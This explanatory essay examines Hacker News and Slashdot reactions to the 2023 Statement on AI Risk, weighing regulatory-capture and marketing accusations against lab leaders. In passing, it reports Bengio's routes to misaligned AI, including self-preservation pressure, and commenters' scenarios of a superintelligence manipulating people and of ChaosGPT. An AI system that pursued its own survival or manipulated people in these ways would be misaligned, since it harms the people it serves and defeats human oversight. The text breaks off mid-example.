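# The Hacker News Reaction to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on Extinction Risk

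## What did the statement say, and why did it reach Hacker News readers at a tense moment?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in The New York Times. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

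Programmers and startup founders argued about the statement on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site owned by the startup investor Y Combinator. Many commenters suspected the lab leaders of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by keeping out competitors. Events in the four weeks before the statement had given them reasons for suspicion. A leaked Google memo had described the big companies as losing their lead to free models, and Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system and threatened to leave the European Union over its planned AI law.

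### The sentence and its omissions

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were discussing many AI risks, but that people still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when people know it and also know that everyone else knows it, so a researcher with private worries can stop assuming that colleagues have none. Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of the risks only in private.

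The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list of signatories. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

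The statement is 22 words long. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence form, and Hendrycks defended it as a way to unite people who disagreed about which dangers mattered most or what to do about them. He told Roose that a list of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that "people might object to small details" in a longer statement.

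The statement left out a good deal to stay that short. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, noted on the day that the statement didn't specify which risks the signatories had in mind, how severe they thought those risks were, how anyone might reduce them or who should do so. It also gave no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who put it at one in three, provided both thought the matter deserved priority.

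CAIS had published something on causes shortly before, in a discussion of Bengio's recent comments, which DW summarised. Bengio described four ways in which an AI system might come to pursue goals that clash with human interests:

- A malicious person could instruct it to do harm.
- Its designers could specify a goal badly, so that it draws the wrong conclusion about what they want.
- It could adopt subgoals that help it reach a human-set target at too great a cost.
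- Over a longer period, something like evolutionary pressure could favour systems that act to preserve themselves.

A reader who met only the sentence got none of this, and had to guess at the mechanism as well as the remedy.

Meyer, writing in Fortune, thought the vagueness had probably attracted Altman and Amodei. In his view, the sentence talked up the power of their technology without committing them to anything that could limit their options. Hendrycks told a colleague of Meyer's that he hoped the statement would prompt more thought about policies that could reduce the risks. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* backed several proposals from the AI ethics community, including making developers legally liable for harm their systems cause and ensuring that humans can step in and override an AI system's decisions. Licensing was not among the proposals it described.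 Readers who took the statement as a request for licences were connecting it with what Altman had said elsewhere.

The timing encouraged Hacker News readers to see the statement as a message to regulators. DW reported that CAIS published it to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss AI regulation.

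### The pause letter

The statement was the second such appeal in about two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, had published an open letter, known here as the pause letter, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders. According to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the signatories urged AI labs to pause training for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They warned of "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful "digital minds."

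The pause letter named an action, the organisations that should take it and a length of time, and it would have affected the leading companies first. Few people at those companies signed. Altman criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause." Meyer observed drily that the 22-word May statement hardly contained more nuance, though it did drop the pause. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the March letter but were not on the May list, while Bengio signed both.

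Anyone comparing the two documents could see that the lab leaders had signed only the one that asked nothing of them. That is a fair observation about the signatures, but it is weaker evidence about the drafting. CAIS, not the companies, published the text, and Hendrycks's reason for leaving out policy applied to hundreds of signatories who ran no AI company.

### How Hacker News works

Hacker News users submit links, and other users vote them up. Each submission has a page of comments, called a thread. According to the site's FAQ, the basic ranking rule is to divide a story's points by a fixed power of the time since someone submitted it. If the power were 1, a story with 100 points after two hours would score 50 and outrank one with 200 points after eight hours, which would score 25. New submissions therefore rise quickly and sink unless votes keep arriving.

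The same rule orders the comments within a thread, so later readers first see the ones that drew votes quickly. Users can also affect the order by flagging posts that break the rules, moderators can intervene, and software demotes overheated discussions. Enough flags can hide a post altogether, though other users can restore it by "vouching" for it. Users with enough "karma" (roughly, the upvotes on their own posts minus the downvotes) can downvote comments, but not stories, and a downvoted comment fades to grey.

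All this makes a thread a poor measure of opinion. A comment's position reflects the votes of whoever was reading, adjusted by software and moderators. According to the FAQ, nobody can work out a ranking from votes and time alone. Threads also close to new comments after two weeks. One that opened on 30 May 2023 closed in mid-June, so nobody could add a comment later with hindsight.

Most Hacker News users write under pseudonyms. Under the site's current guidelines, they may use throwaway accounts for sensitive information but are otherwise expected to keep an identity that others can relate to. A commenter who claims to work at an AI lab may well do so, but readers usually can't check. Users are also expected to assume good faith, answer the strongest plausible version of what someone has said, and not insinuate that others are shills. In practice, they have plenty of room to doubt the motives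 of a chief executive in the news, which is different from accusing a fellow commenter.

Altman had himself been formally in charge of Hacker News for part of his time as president of Y Combinator, from 2014 to 2019. In November 2014, in *An Update on Hacker News*, Altman (2014) thanked users for flagging and downvoting bad comments and explained changes to the flagging system. The following April, in *New Hacker News Guideline*, Altman (2015) announced a rule against "gratuitous negativity" and contrasted critical thinking, which he welcomed, with "shallow cynicism." That September, in *Two HN Announcements*, Altman (2015) explained that the site would become an autonomous unit within Y Combinator. The moderator Daniel Gackle would head it and report directly to Altman, with the option of going to the firm's board of overseers instead.

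By May 2023, Altman had been gone from Y Combinator for about four years, but the firm still owned and funded Hacker News. The site's staff say they are editorially independent and moderate less when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic. Altman had once written to the site's users about how to behave in the comments, and long-standing users were now discussing him there.

### From the Google memo to the statement

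On 4 May 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) made public an internal Google document that someone had leaked on a public chat server. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) identified the document's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. A "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for an advantage, such as patents, size or a high cost of entry, that stops competitors from mounting a credible challenge. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one in AI, and that open-source developers were overtaking both.

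Sernau's argument began with LLaMA, a language model whose code Meta had released on 24 February. Within about a week somebody leaked its weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves, and anyone could then run and alter it. A method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made altering it take much less computation. Retraining a model normally means adjusting very large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves the original grid unchanged and learns a correction to it, made by multiplying two thin grids together. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, a full correction has about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. Sernau put the possible reduction at a factor of several thousand.

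He then listed what hobbyists and universities had done within weeks. One person had got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, though too slowly to be useful. Several universities had together trained a model called Vicuna for $300. Another model, Koala, cost $100 to train, and in more than half of comparisons human judges either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He doubted that customers would keep paying for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

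The memo was one employee's opinion. Patel and Ahmad had verified that it was genuine but disagreed with it, as did other researchers they asked. Hassabis later said that he believed it was real and rejected its conclusions, but added that he had not read it in detail. The argument also has a weak point, which Sernau partly acknowledged. Much of the cheap progress depended on weights that Meta had paid to produce, so tuning a model for $100 shows little about the cost of building the next one from scratch.

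For a suspicious reader, though, the memo supplied a motive. If technology no longer protected the leading companies from free competitors, a law might.

Twelve days later, on 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (BigDATAwire, 2023). Companies would need permission to develop or release such models. He favoured a new agency to run the system, with the power to revoke licences. BigDATAwire reported that some people disdained the idea while some AI experts applauded it.

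Altman had anticipated the complaint that licensing would shut out new entrants and open-source models. According to *AI #12*, a blog post by thezvi from that week, he repeatedly said that licensing should begin only at high levels of power. He suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computing used or, preferably, by what a model could do. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who testified beside him, took up his warning against shutting out smaller players. People who heard only that OpenAI wanted licences missed this qualification. It left open how high the threshold would be and whether it would stay there as free models improved.

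In the week before the statement, Altman and two other OpenAI executives went further and proposed an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Roose reported. By then Altman was touring Europe, where lawmakers were in the late stages of drafting the AI Act. On 24 May he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the law but might have to "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. The reason, according to Perrigo (2023) in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, was that the draft might class large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as "high risk," which would bring additional safety requirements. OpenAI had argued that such models were not inherently high-risk. Altman called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered.

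Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied on Twitter on 25 May that there was "no point in attempting blackmail," as Malay Mail (2023) reported. On 26 May, two days after making the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave," which DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called a U-turn.

A Reuters story that ran in the Daily Sabah (2023) the same day opened with a contrast many people had noticed. Altman had urged lawmakers for months to write new rules, and now he was threatening to leave over some. The two positions can be consistent, since a person may want strict control of future, more powerful systems and still think a particular draft burdens existing ones too heavily. But Altman had proposed rules for models above a threshold nobody had yet set, and the rules he objected to could apply to the product OpenAI was already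 selling.

Four days after the reversal, CAIS published the statement with Altman's name near the top. The same day, EU officials announced that Breton would meet him in San Francisco in June to discuss how OpenAI would implement the AI Act.

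## What did Hacker News commenters say about the statement?

According to a comment posted that week on the Effective Altruism Forum, the statement made the front page of Hacker News, where the most common objection was that the AI labs were attempting regulatory capture. The Forum is a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom count AI among the largest dangers. When the Forum commenter looked, the first two comments in the Hacker News thread both alleged regulatory capture. Many users had argued back, and the commenter thought some of the discussion was surprisingly good.

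The account is only a few lines long, with no quotes, votes or comment count, so readers can't tell from it how people argued or how far ahead the accusation was. Its writer sympathised with the statement and so had little reason to exaggerate the hostility, which makes the claim that capture came first fairly credible. The praise for the replies deserves less weight, since a supporter would be inclined to like them.

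Hacker News users probably had several threads in which to argue about the statement. *Tech world warns risk of extincition from AI* (theteams.kr, 2023) has five headlines about it among what appear to be copies of that day's Hacker News submissions. One attributed the warning to "OpenAI execs," another to the "AI industry and researchers" and a third to "experts." Readers who clicked on the first already knew that a company was involved and may have been looking for its motives.

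Another Forum user replied that the accusation made no sense for most of the signatories, who were academics. But only three of the first six people named by the Center for AI Safety were professors (Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley). The other three were the lab leaders. A third Forum user passed on an argument that professors could have a motive too, because warning about extinction could draw attention away from nearer harms that they contribute to and could fix, and signing didn't oblige them to change anything about their work.

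The suspicion extended beyond programmers. One Forum user noticed that it was also the most common objection in the comments under a Financial Times article. Another quoted a 4 June Telegraph piece arguing that large companies can absorb the cost of heavy regulation, while for new entrants it "can be a killer."

A comment thread is good evidence that people made an argument and that other readers voted for it, but poor evidence of what software developers in general believed. Commenters and voters select themselves, whereas a poll of developers would choose its respondents. Someone annoyed by a headline also has more reason to comment than someone who finds it reasonable. The order of comments changes by the hour, so the two that were at the top when the Forum commenter looked may have moved down by evening.

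### An earlier thread about OpenAI's motives

Hacker News users had raised this suspicion before the statement appeared on the site. Shortly before 30 May, a user called foadm asked two questions in *Why is OpenAI pushing for regulation so much?*, an "Ask HN" post, which is a type of submission for asking other users a question. One of the answers links to the leaked Google memo, so it dates from after 4 May.

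The commenter foadm thought people "ridiculously overstated" the dangers of AI and wanted an example, or a sequence of actions, that would end in disaster. foadm reasoned that if an AI system with internet access were told to hack the Pentagon and succeeded, Chinese and Russian hackers must have done the same long ago. This argument assumes that an AI system can't do anything a well-funded team of people hasn't already done, an assumption that people who fear extinction expect to prove false.

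The second question was whether OpenAI was being honest. foadm suggested that Microsoft and Google might instead be making deals with governments so that competitors would be unlikely to emerge.

Five answers survive in a copy of the thread, and all address the second question. The commenter rvz gave the most detailed commercial explanation. rvz wrote that open-source research threatened OpenAI's business, and that the company couldn't win a "race to zero" against rivals such as Stability AI and Apple that had already reached the finish line. In such a race, competitors undercut one another until the product is free, which hurts a company that sells access to a model more than one that makes its money from phones.

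According to rvz, OpenAI therefore turned to governments, spreading "doomsday tales" to get them to wipe out open-source models and allow only "licensed" and "compliant" ones. rvz also linked to a Reuters report that OpenAI was preparing its own open-source model, and took this to be part of the plan. The report fits a simpler explanation at least as well, that OpenAI had no objection to free models of modest ability. Altman had told the Senate that licensing should begin only at high levels of capability, which none of the five answers mentions.

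cratermoon made a broader version of the charge, in which the victims were newcomers of any kind. The rules OpenAI wanted would write its business model into law and lock them out. Bostonian quoted Adam Smith's remark, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. The same was often true, Bostonian added, when businessmen talked to politicians. Bostonian was also the only one of the five to admit to being unable to prove the point, calling it "a cynical take."

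Peritract listed four ways OpenAI gained from exaggerating the danger, only one of which was about competitors. The others were that talk of extinction excited people about the product, steered regulation towards the wrong problems and gave the company a way to dismiss other critics. Peritract wrote that "none of the robot god stuff is real", but found language models "really exciting" and thought the people who warned of catastrophe were doing their own valuable work a disservice.

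ftxbro named regulatory capture as one reason but offered another beside it. OpenAI might expect regulation whatever it did, and want to earn some goodwill with the regulators by getting there first. A company could behave like that without wishing to exclude anybody, and while believing its own warnings.

rvz's last point concerned Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Altman had co-founded. Worldcoin scans people's eyes to confirm that each account belongs to a real and unique person. rvz called it "crypto snake-oil," a cure that Altman was promoting for a world full of AI fakes, which his other company was helping to create. This accusation doesn't depend on licensing at all, since Worldcoin could profit from public worry about fakes even if no government passed a law. But fakery is a much smaller danger than extinction, and a person could sell protection against one without having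 invented the other.

The answers are limited evidence of opinion on the site because foadm asked about OpenAI's motives and suggested a discreditable one, which invited replies from people who already had a theory. Nobody described the sequence of actions that foadm had asked for first.

Not all supporters of open-source software agreed with rvz. In early May, readers of LWN, a news site for Linux and free-software developers, discussed the same leaked memo. In *Much ado about censored*, ekj (2023) distinguished between restricting an AI system to prevent runaway self-improvement and restricting a chatbot so that it doesn't discuss anything that might embarrass a company's shareholders. ekj thought good open-source alternatives would limit the second. A day earlier, in *Human extinction from alignment problems*, roc (2023) was enthusiastic about open source in general but felt differently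 about AI. LeCun and others had long asked why an AI system would want to destroy humanity. roc answered that people would tell it to, if only for amusement, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose creator had given it that goal.

### The same accusation on Slashdot

Readers of Slashdot, another long-running technology site, argued about the statement on the day it appeared. They left 199 comments under *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a post based on Roose's article. Slashdot's moderators score comments from −1 to 5 and can label them "Insightful" or "Interesting." Comments by established users start at 2, so a 2 without a label often means that no moderator rated the comment.

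Some Slashdot commenters shared the suspicion on Hacker News that the companies had commercial motives. The first commenter asked why the companies couldn't just stop building the thing they feared, and compared them to a murderer pleading, "Stop me before I kill again." Someone replied that the executives were telling investors that a product capable of wiping out humanity must be worth buying into, and that they knew complicated rules favour established companies over startups. Another commenter thought the leading companies wanted the government to secure their lead because the field was moving too fast for them to keep it for long.

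One commenter suspected that the warnings would help AI companies by discrediting regulation. If the public heard endless predictions about the Terminator, the commenter wrote, it would miss the subtler ways in which companies could use AI to exploit and control people, and by 2040 anyone who asked for regulation would sound like one of the old doomsday prophets. The capture theory instead holds that the warnings help the companies by bringing regulation about. A company could want strict rules for its rivals and none for its own conduct, but a critic who makes both charges has to explain which rules the company wants.

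Several people defended the executives against the first commenter, or at least explained why they might carry on. One proposed telling Russia, China and North Korea not to build AI, then telling the rest of the world, and asked to be told when the first step was done. Another compared the statement to Facebook's requests for regulation, arguing that no company will give up money to its competitors, even if it thinks stopping would be good for society, and that a rule binding all of them makes stopping easier. On that view, a company that is both greedy and worried would be expected to ask for regulation.

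Slashdot's scores don't match the order that the Forum commenter saw on Hacker News. At least nine Slashdot comments reached the maximum score of 5, and none of them alleged regulatory capture. The closest was a prediction that AI would make a few rich people richer at everyone else's expense. Two replies that accused the companies of wanting rules to protect their position were scored 2 and labelled "Insightful". These scores are weak evidence that Slashdot readers were less cynical, because a handful of moderators can lift a comment to 5, and they reward entertainment as well as argument. One of the nine comments explained why AI can't account for our failure to find alien civilisations, and another recommended a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

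### Arguments about the risk itself

Many Slashdot comments had nothing to do with companies signing the statement. The most technical objection was that ChatGPT is only a language model. The commenter said it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) in a single pass through its network, with no loop in which it could compute further. In the commenter's view, the real danger was people who would connect such a model to the internet for spam, phishing and attacks on websites.

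In May 2023, a Hacker News user called jonthepirate posted that "AI" was a misnomer because GPT had failed the basic reasoning problems the user tried and was merely matching patterns. Describing a language model as a next-token predictor is right about one token but incomplete about a whole answer. The model adds each token to its input and runs again, so a long reply involves hundreds of passes, each building on the text so far. A Slashdot commenter answered a similar objection by saying that language models weren't the systems that worried people. In that commenter's view, they had attracted attention because they suddenly handled language at a level that had seemed to require general intelligence, and this made the older worries harder to put off.

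The commenter who worried about bad actors also expected websites to need proof that their users were human, and suggested that Apple might certify this with fingerprints or face scans. The comment ended with a mock certificate that its author was human. Worldcoin was selling a solution to the same problem, but the commenter had no evident stake in that project.

Others doubted that software could wipe out humanity, because it depended on human labour. Robots can't repair themselves or build factories, one wrote, so an AI system that killed everyone would soon perish too. Another recalled that car production had faltered during the pandemic because people stayed at home, and wondered who was supplying the parts for the Terminator's robot army. The reply was that a superintelligent system would see this too, so it would keep people alive and manipulate them until it no longer needed them.

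One of the highest-scoring comments described a catastrophe that didn't require hostile AI. In it, robots take over every job, people stop learning how to do anything, and then a solar storm on the scale of the Carrington Event of 1859 destroys the robots. Everyone starves or survives in a new stone age. Another commenter worried about a doomsday cult making a "super corona" in a basement. Someone replied that lack of knowledge wasn't what held such a cult back, and that even skilled researchers couldn't make one quickly or easily, with or without AI.

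Some commenters accepted that AI might be dangerous but ranked it below other threats. One wanted to deal first with nuclear war, new diseases and climate change, and said that if a chatbot could launch nuclear weapons, the problem would still be the weapons. In a reply to a similar comment, which scored 5, a user objected to treating the threats separately, arguing that AI-made propaganda and mass unemployment could make a war more likely, so each new threat multiplied the others.

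A defender of the statement, also at 5, argued that the probability need not be high. Whether someone put the chance of extinction at 10% or 0.001%, it wasn't zero, and the commenter said even a remote chance should count as a near certainty. That goes too far. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify a lot of effort, but a 10% risk justifies far more than a 0.001% risk, and anyone deciding how much to spend on pandemics or nuclear weapons instead would need to know which it was.

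Slashdot commenters disagreed about how soon the risk might matter. One was almost certain that superintelligence would arrive before the end of 2023. Another thought it might take a hundred years, reasoning that the fastest supercomputer needed ten minutes to simulate one second of a brain moving an eye muscle. That comparison is relevant only if AI has to copy the brain. A third, who claimed to work on related systems, expected dangerous ones in five to twenty years. This commenter wrote that language models had no goals of their own and that the danger would come when somebody, most likely a military developer, joined one to a system that could change itself.

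## Is the suspicion of the lab leaders a good argument?

Commenters on Hacker News and Slashdot tended to mix four accusations: that the lab leaders wanted rules that would exclude their rivals, that warning of extinction advertised how powerful their product was, that they would stop building AI if they believed the warning, and that they were drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing. These accusations need separate answers because one can be true when another is false. An executive who sincerely fears AI may still want to keep competitors out, and one who is only advertising has no reason to stop building it.

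### Rules that exclude rivals

The economics behind the capture theory are sound. Suppose a licensing rule costs every company, whatever its size, $10 million a year in tests, staff and lawyers (the figures are invented). That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion and 50% for one that takes in $20 million. The large company could cover the cost by raising its prices about 1%, which few customers would notice, while the small one would have to raise its prices by half. A startup with no sales yet couldn't pass the cost on to customers at all. If losing a few competitors is worth more than $10 million a year to the large company, the rule leaves it better off.

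How far this applies depends on how the rules are drafted. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would take the same share from every company. The capability threshold that Altman had suggested to the Senate would spare companies with less capable models the cost. But a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI must eventually cross that threshold, so the exemption helps hobbyists more than serious challengers. Regulatory capture by AI companies has since become a research subject. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) set out to map the industry's interference in regulation and governments' complicity in it.

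Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that licensing could do damage even if the people who proposed it were sincere. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning and gives away software for it. He was answering a white paper on regulating the most capable models. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

Howard argued that a large model is a general-purpose tool, so nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the model for new purposes, study its weights and use its output to build the next one, so they improve their models faster than outsiders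 can. Licensing adds to this lead, because a newcomer must get permission before building anything as good as the best existing model. Howard thought the board that grants permission would potentially be the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for capture.

Howard preferred to regulate how models are used. Someone who did harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is the weakest step in the essay, since he also argued that weights are easy to copy and that people would obtain them through bribery, blackmail or theft. If he is right about theft, a company that trains a dangerous model has created a hazard before it sells anything. This objection doesn't affect his worry about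 concentrated power, which would apply however dangerous the models were.

None of this counts directly against the statement, which proposes no rule. Someone who shared Howard's fear of licensing could have signed it without contradiction. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, was on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories by 31 May. His company was known for releasing its models openly, and the Hacker News commenter rvz had listed it among the rivals that threatened OpenAI. Two researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, appear on the longer list from October 2024. Meta fits the capture theory better, since it had released LLaMA and none of its leaders signed.

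A milder version of the accusation doesn't depend on the statement proposing a rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then been given a say when lawmakers wrote it. A public warning could get AI executives the same say. The newspaper also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated about a link between the campaign and the executives' calls for regulation. CAIS didn't immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment. It is reasonable to ask who funded CAIS, but none of this is evidence that the AI companies did.

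### Who signed

The capture theory also doesn't easily explain why most of the signatories signed. People at AI companies were a minority, though Roose called the signatories "industry leaders." CAIS listed a job beside nearly every name, and the table below groups the signatories by job. People with both a university and a company post, such as Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic, count as company staff. AI companies include large technology firms such as Microsoft, and "other" includes charities, politicians, writers and businesses outside AI.

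| Copy of the list | Names | University or public research | AI companies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | 376 | 255 (68%) | 75 (20%) | 46 (12%) |
| October 2024 | 689 | 386 (56%) | 163 (24%) | 140 (20%) |
| January 2026, prominent names only | 50 | 22 (44%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |

The day after publication, about two-thirds of the signatories were academics, and 301 names would have remained without the company staff. Among the fifty prominent names that the Center for AI Safety displayed in January 2026, there were almost as many company staff as academics. A reader who looked only at the top of the page could easily have taken the statement for an industry letter.

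Job titles don't reveal shares, consulting work or research grants. Hinton counts as an academic here, though he had just left Google. The method also gives a professor of art at Wright State University the same weight as a professor of computer science.

Academics can have something to gain too. An Effective Altruism Forum user had already passed on the argument that a distant danger lets professors neglect nearer ones. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, went further in the magazine Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most were genuinely concerned, but he suspected other motives too. A public that believes AI could end humanity is easily persuaded that AI scientists' work is important. He predicted that "mitigating the risk" would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs, so some professors could expect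 money.

This is a fair point about people who work on AI, and especially about those who work on its safety. It does little to explain why physicists at Oxford and Stanford signed, or why the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett did. They had less to gain, but they also knew less than AI researchers about how the systems work. Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss, because they had the expertise and were warning about a technology they had spent their careers building.

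### Warnings as advertising

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was a good way for an executive like Altman to market AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* found the same technique in a post where Altman called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history.

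Calo explained how such marketing could work. A customer who hears that AI might end the world may conclude it is powerful enough to transform a business, and worry about being left behind. Politicians may likewise worry about falling behind China, and decide to invest more in AI or regulate it less.

Soroush Pour, a technologist who had taken a sabbatical to study the risks of AI, found the idea far-fetched. He asked who would promote a company by announcing that its product could wipe out humanity. Calo's account answers that question fairly well, but Pour had a stronger argument, which is that two of the lab leaders had written about the danger before they had an AI product to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, discussed it in his doctoral dissertation, before the company existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence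 was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Other executives who had AI to sell mostly avoided the subject or played it down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called them overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, said in June 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. If talk of extinction reliably helped sell software, more of them would presumably have tried it. But OpenAI was much younger than these companies and needed attention more, so the comparison doesn't settle Altman's motives. His 2015 post doesn't show that he signed in 2023 for the same reason either, because he could have believed the warning for years and later discovered that it was also good publicity.

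### If they believed it, they would stop

PC Gamer made this objection in its headline, *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* (2023). Futurism wrote that Altman was probably doing more than anyone else to create advanced AI.

On the day CAIS published the statement, Howard published a more careful version of the objection with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI on society. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. But the three didn't think most signatories believed this. They thought most expected runaway AI to require a significant scientific advance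 that nobody could yet anticipate. An executive who expects the danger in twenty years can keep selling today's chatbot without hypocrisy, but has to explain why the matter is urgent.

Pour replied to the three on his blog soon afterwards. He argued that a company that stopped alone would leave the race to others that cared less about safety, so only governments acting together could solve the problem. He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated.

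A worried executive might reason from hypothetical numbers like these. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% while a careful company leads, 15% if that company drops out and a careless one takes over, and 2% if every company slows down together. An executive who believed these figures would keep building, because dropping out alone would raise the risk, and would ask for a rule that made every company slow down, which is roughly what Altman did.

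Pour's reply excuses less than it seems to. It depends on the executive's own company being the careful one, which every executive in the race can believe. It also leaves out the company's effect on its competitors. A leading company attracts investors and imitators, and if its products make the others hurry, the risk may be higher with the company in the race than without it. At most, the argument justifies staying near the front. It doesn't justify launching products as fast as possible or resisting rules that would also bind competitors.

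The pause letter had offered the leaders something close to what Pour's reply calls for. It applied to every lab at once, so fear of falling behind the others was a poor reason not to sign. An executive who objected that nobody could enforce a voluntary pause would have reason to ask for an enforceable one.

### Attention to present harms

Lazar and colleagues argued mainly that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks were just as important as extinction and much more urgent. They thought people using AI maliciously or recklessly were likely to cause the harms feared from a rogue system much sooner. AI was already causing concentrated harm, and they expected it to worsen inequality and help governments and corporations undermine freedom. They doubted that a society that neglected these problems could handle a harder one later. They also noted that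 the executives who signed were best placed to gain power from AI, and warned against "Prometheans" who wanted both to profit from fire and to be the trusted firefighters.

Calo suggested that companies might prefer to talk about the distant danger because working on it would cost them far less than correcting biased or unreliable systems. Correcting those systems takes staff and money, and the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of the people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. In response to the argument that society could deal with both, he said that money and attention are finite, and that CAIS seemed to accept this by using the word "priority."

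Pour answered that extinction is final, while people can recover from inequality or concentrated power, so he considered those harms categorically less important. He also thought the risk of extinction was urgent, because Hassabis expected human-level AI within a decade and Hinton within twenty years, and he believed the problem was too hard to leave until then.

His argument about urgency is stronger than his argument about finality, since a danger decades away can be urgent if preparing for it takes decades. The argument about finality depends on how likely extinction is. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction might deserve less effort than a near-certain loss of political freedom. People also might not recover from concentrated power if the powerful controlled very capable AI, an outcome Howard feared licensing would bring about.

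In its press release, CAIS called it crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people around the world were already feeling, and it had not asked anyone to ignore them. Some measures would address both present harms and future risks. Legal liability for developers, which CAIS backed a week later, could cover a discriminatory hiring tool as well as a catastrophe. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that could reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones, so they agreed with CAIS more on policy than on what to call a priority. Talk of extinction may take attention from present harms, or it may make people take AI more seriously in general, but neither Calo nor Lazar and colleagues offered any measurements of its effect.

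### How much a doubtful motive matters

AI might still be dangerous even if all four accusations were true. A fire-alarm salesman has a reason to tell people that houses burn down, and he is right that they do. But his warning is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to sell.

Likelihood ratios can express the difference. A signature's likelihood ratio is the chance that a person would sign if the danger were serious, divided by the chance that they would sign if it weren't. Readers multiply their earlier odds that the danger is serious by this ratio to get their new odds.

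Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader initially puts the chance that the danger is serious at 20%. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25.

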